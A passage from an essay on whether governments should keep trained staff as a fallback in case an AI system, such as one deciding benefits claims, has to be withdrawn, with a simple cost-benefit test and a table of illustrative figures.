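They do prepare for losing electricity, but with the aim of restoring it. Hospitals have generators, and Britain's grid engineers practise restarting the network. The equivalent for AI would be spare models and data centres, which may be all a country needs in an outage but would not help in a reversal.

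The difference is that a government is more likely to want to withdraw AI than electricity. Ministers could discover that an AI model has been making bad decisions about benefits claims, and they might find the same fault in every office that uses it. AI models also change every few months, so a good record with the last one is weaker evidence about the next.

The objection holds for some uses of AI and could hold for more in future. If an AI system has worked reliably for many years, engineers understand why it works, and nobody abroad can cut off access to it, the chance of losing it may become too small to justify paying for a human fallback. The US Navy made a similar and reasonable decision in the 1990s when it stopped teaching navigation by the stars, but it resumed the training when the threat of cyberattacks grew.

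Another reply to the worry about lost skills is that people who stop doing one job by hand can get better at another. Park, Kim and Han tested this in a two-skill version of their model. Total capability rose slightly when people spent all the time they saved on the second skill, but only while AI was still bad at it. This result depends on the same doubtful equations, but it fairly describes the benefits office's problem if the office moves officers from claims to appeals and AI later decides those too.

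### What keeping the ability is worth

Whether to keep a fallback depends on what it costs and how much harm it would prevent. If keeping the capacity costs *c* a year, the yearly chance of a withdrawal is *p*, and a withdrawal without that capacity would cost *L* more than one with it, then keeping it pays when

$$pL > c$$

Suppose that keeping enough practised people across a group of benefits offices costs £8 million a year, and that a withdrawal would cost £500 million more without them. Keeping them is worth the money if the chance of a withdrawal is above 1.6% a year. At 2%, they prevent an average loss of £10 million a year, but at 1% they prevent only £5 million, and the money would be better spent on something else.

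Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, so the calculation will rarely settle an argument by itself, but it does help people see which estimates they disagree about. An official who wants to cut the £8 million should be willing to say that a withdrawal would happen less than about once every 60 years, or that it would cost much less than £500 million.

The £500 million needs as much scrutiny as the probability. It should include harm to claimants as well as money, and leave out losses that the country would suffer even with the practised staff. If those staff could prevent only £300 million of the loss, the capacity wouldn't be worth its cost at 2% either. However, the test counts only withdrawals that happen, so it leaves out the benefit of having an off switch that managers can use without causing unacceptable harm.

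A cheaper option may also be better than keeping enough people to take over at once. The offices could keep a few experts, their manuals and a small training programme. Suppose this costs £1 million a year and would prevent £200 million of the loss, because the offices could rebuild in three years rather than starting from nothing.

| Yearly chance of withdrawal | Net value of the full capacity | Net value of the small core |
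|---|---|---|
| 1% | −£3 million | £1 million |
| 2% | £2 million | £3 million |
| 3% | £7 million | £5 million |

With these invented figures, the small core is worth having when the chance of a withdrawal is above 0.5% a year, and the full capacity is the better choice only above about 2.3%. The small core would be a poor choice for heart monitoring, because patients can't wait three years. Keeping six experts who still teach might be enough for a service that could count on long notice.
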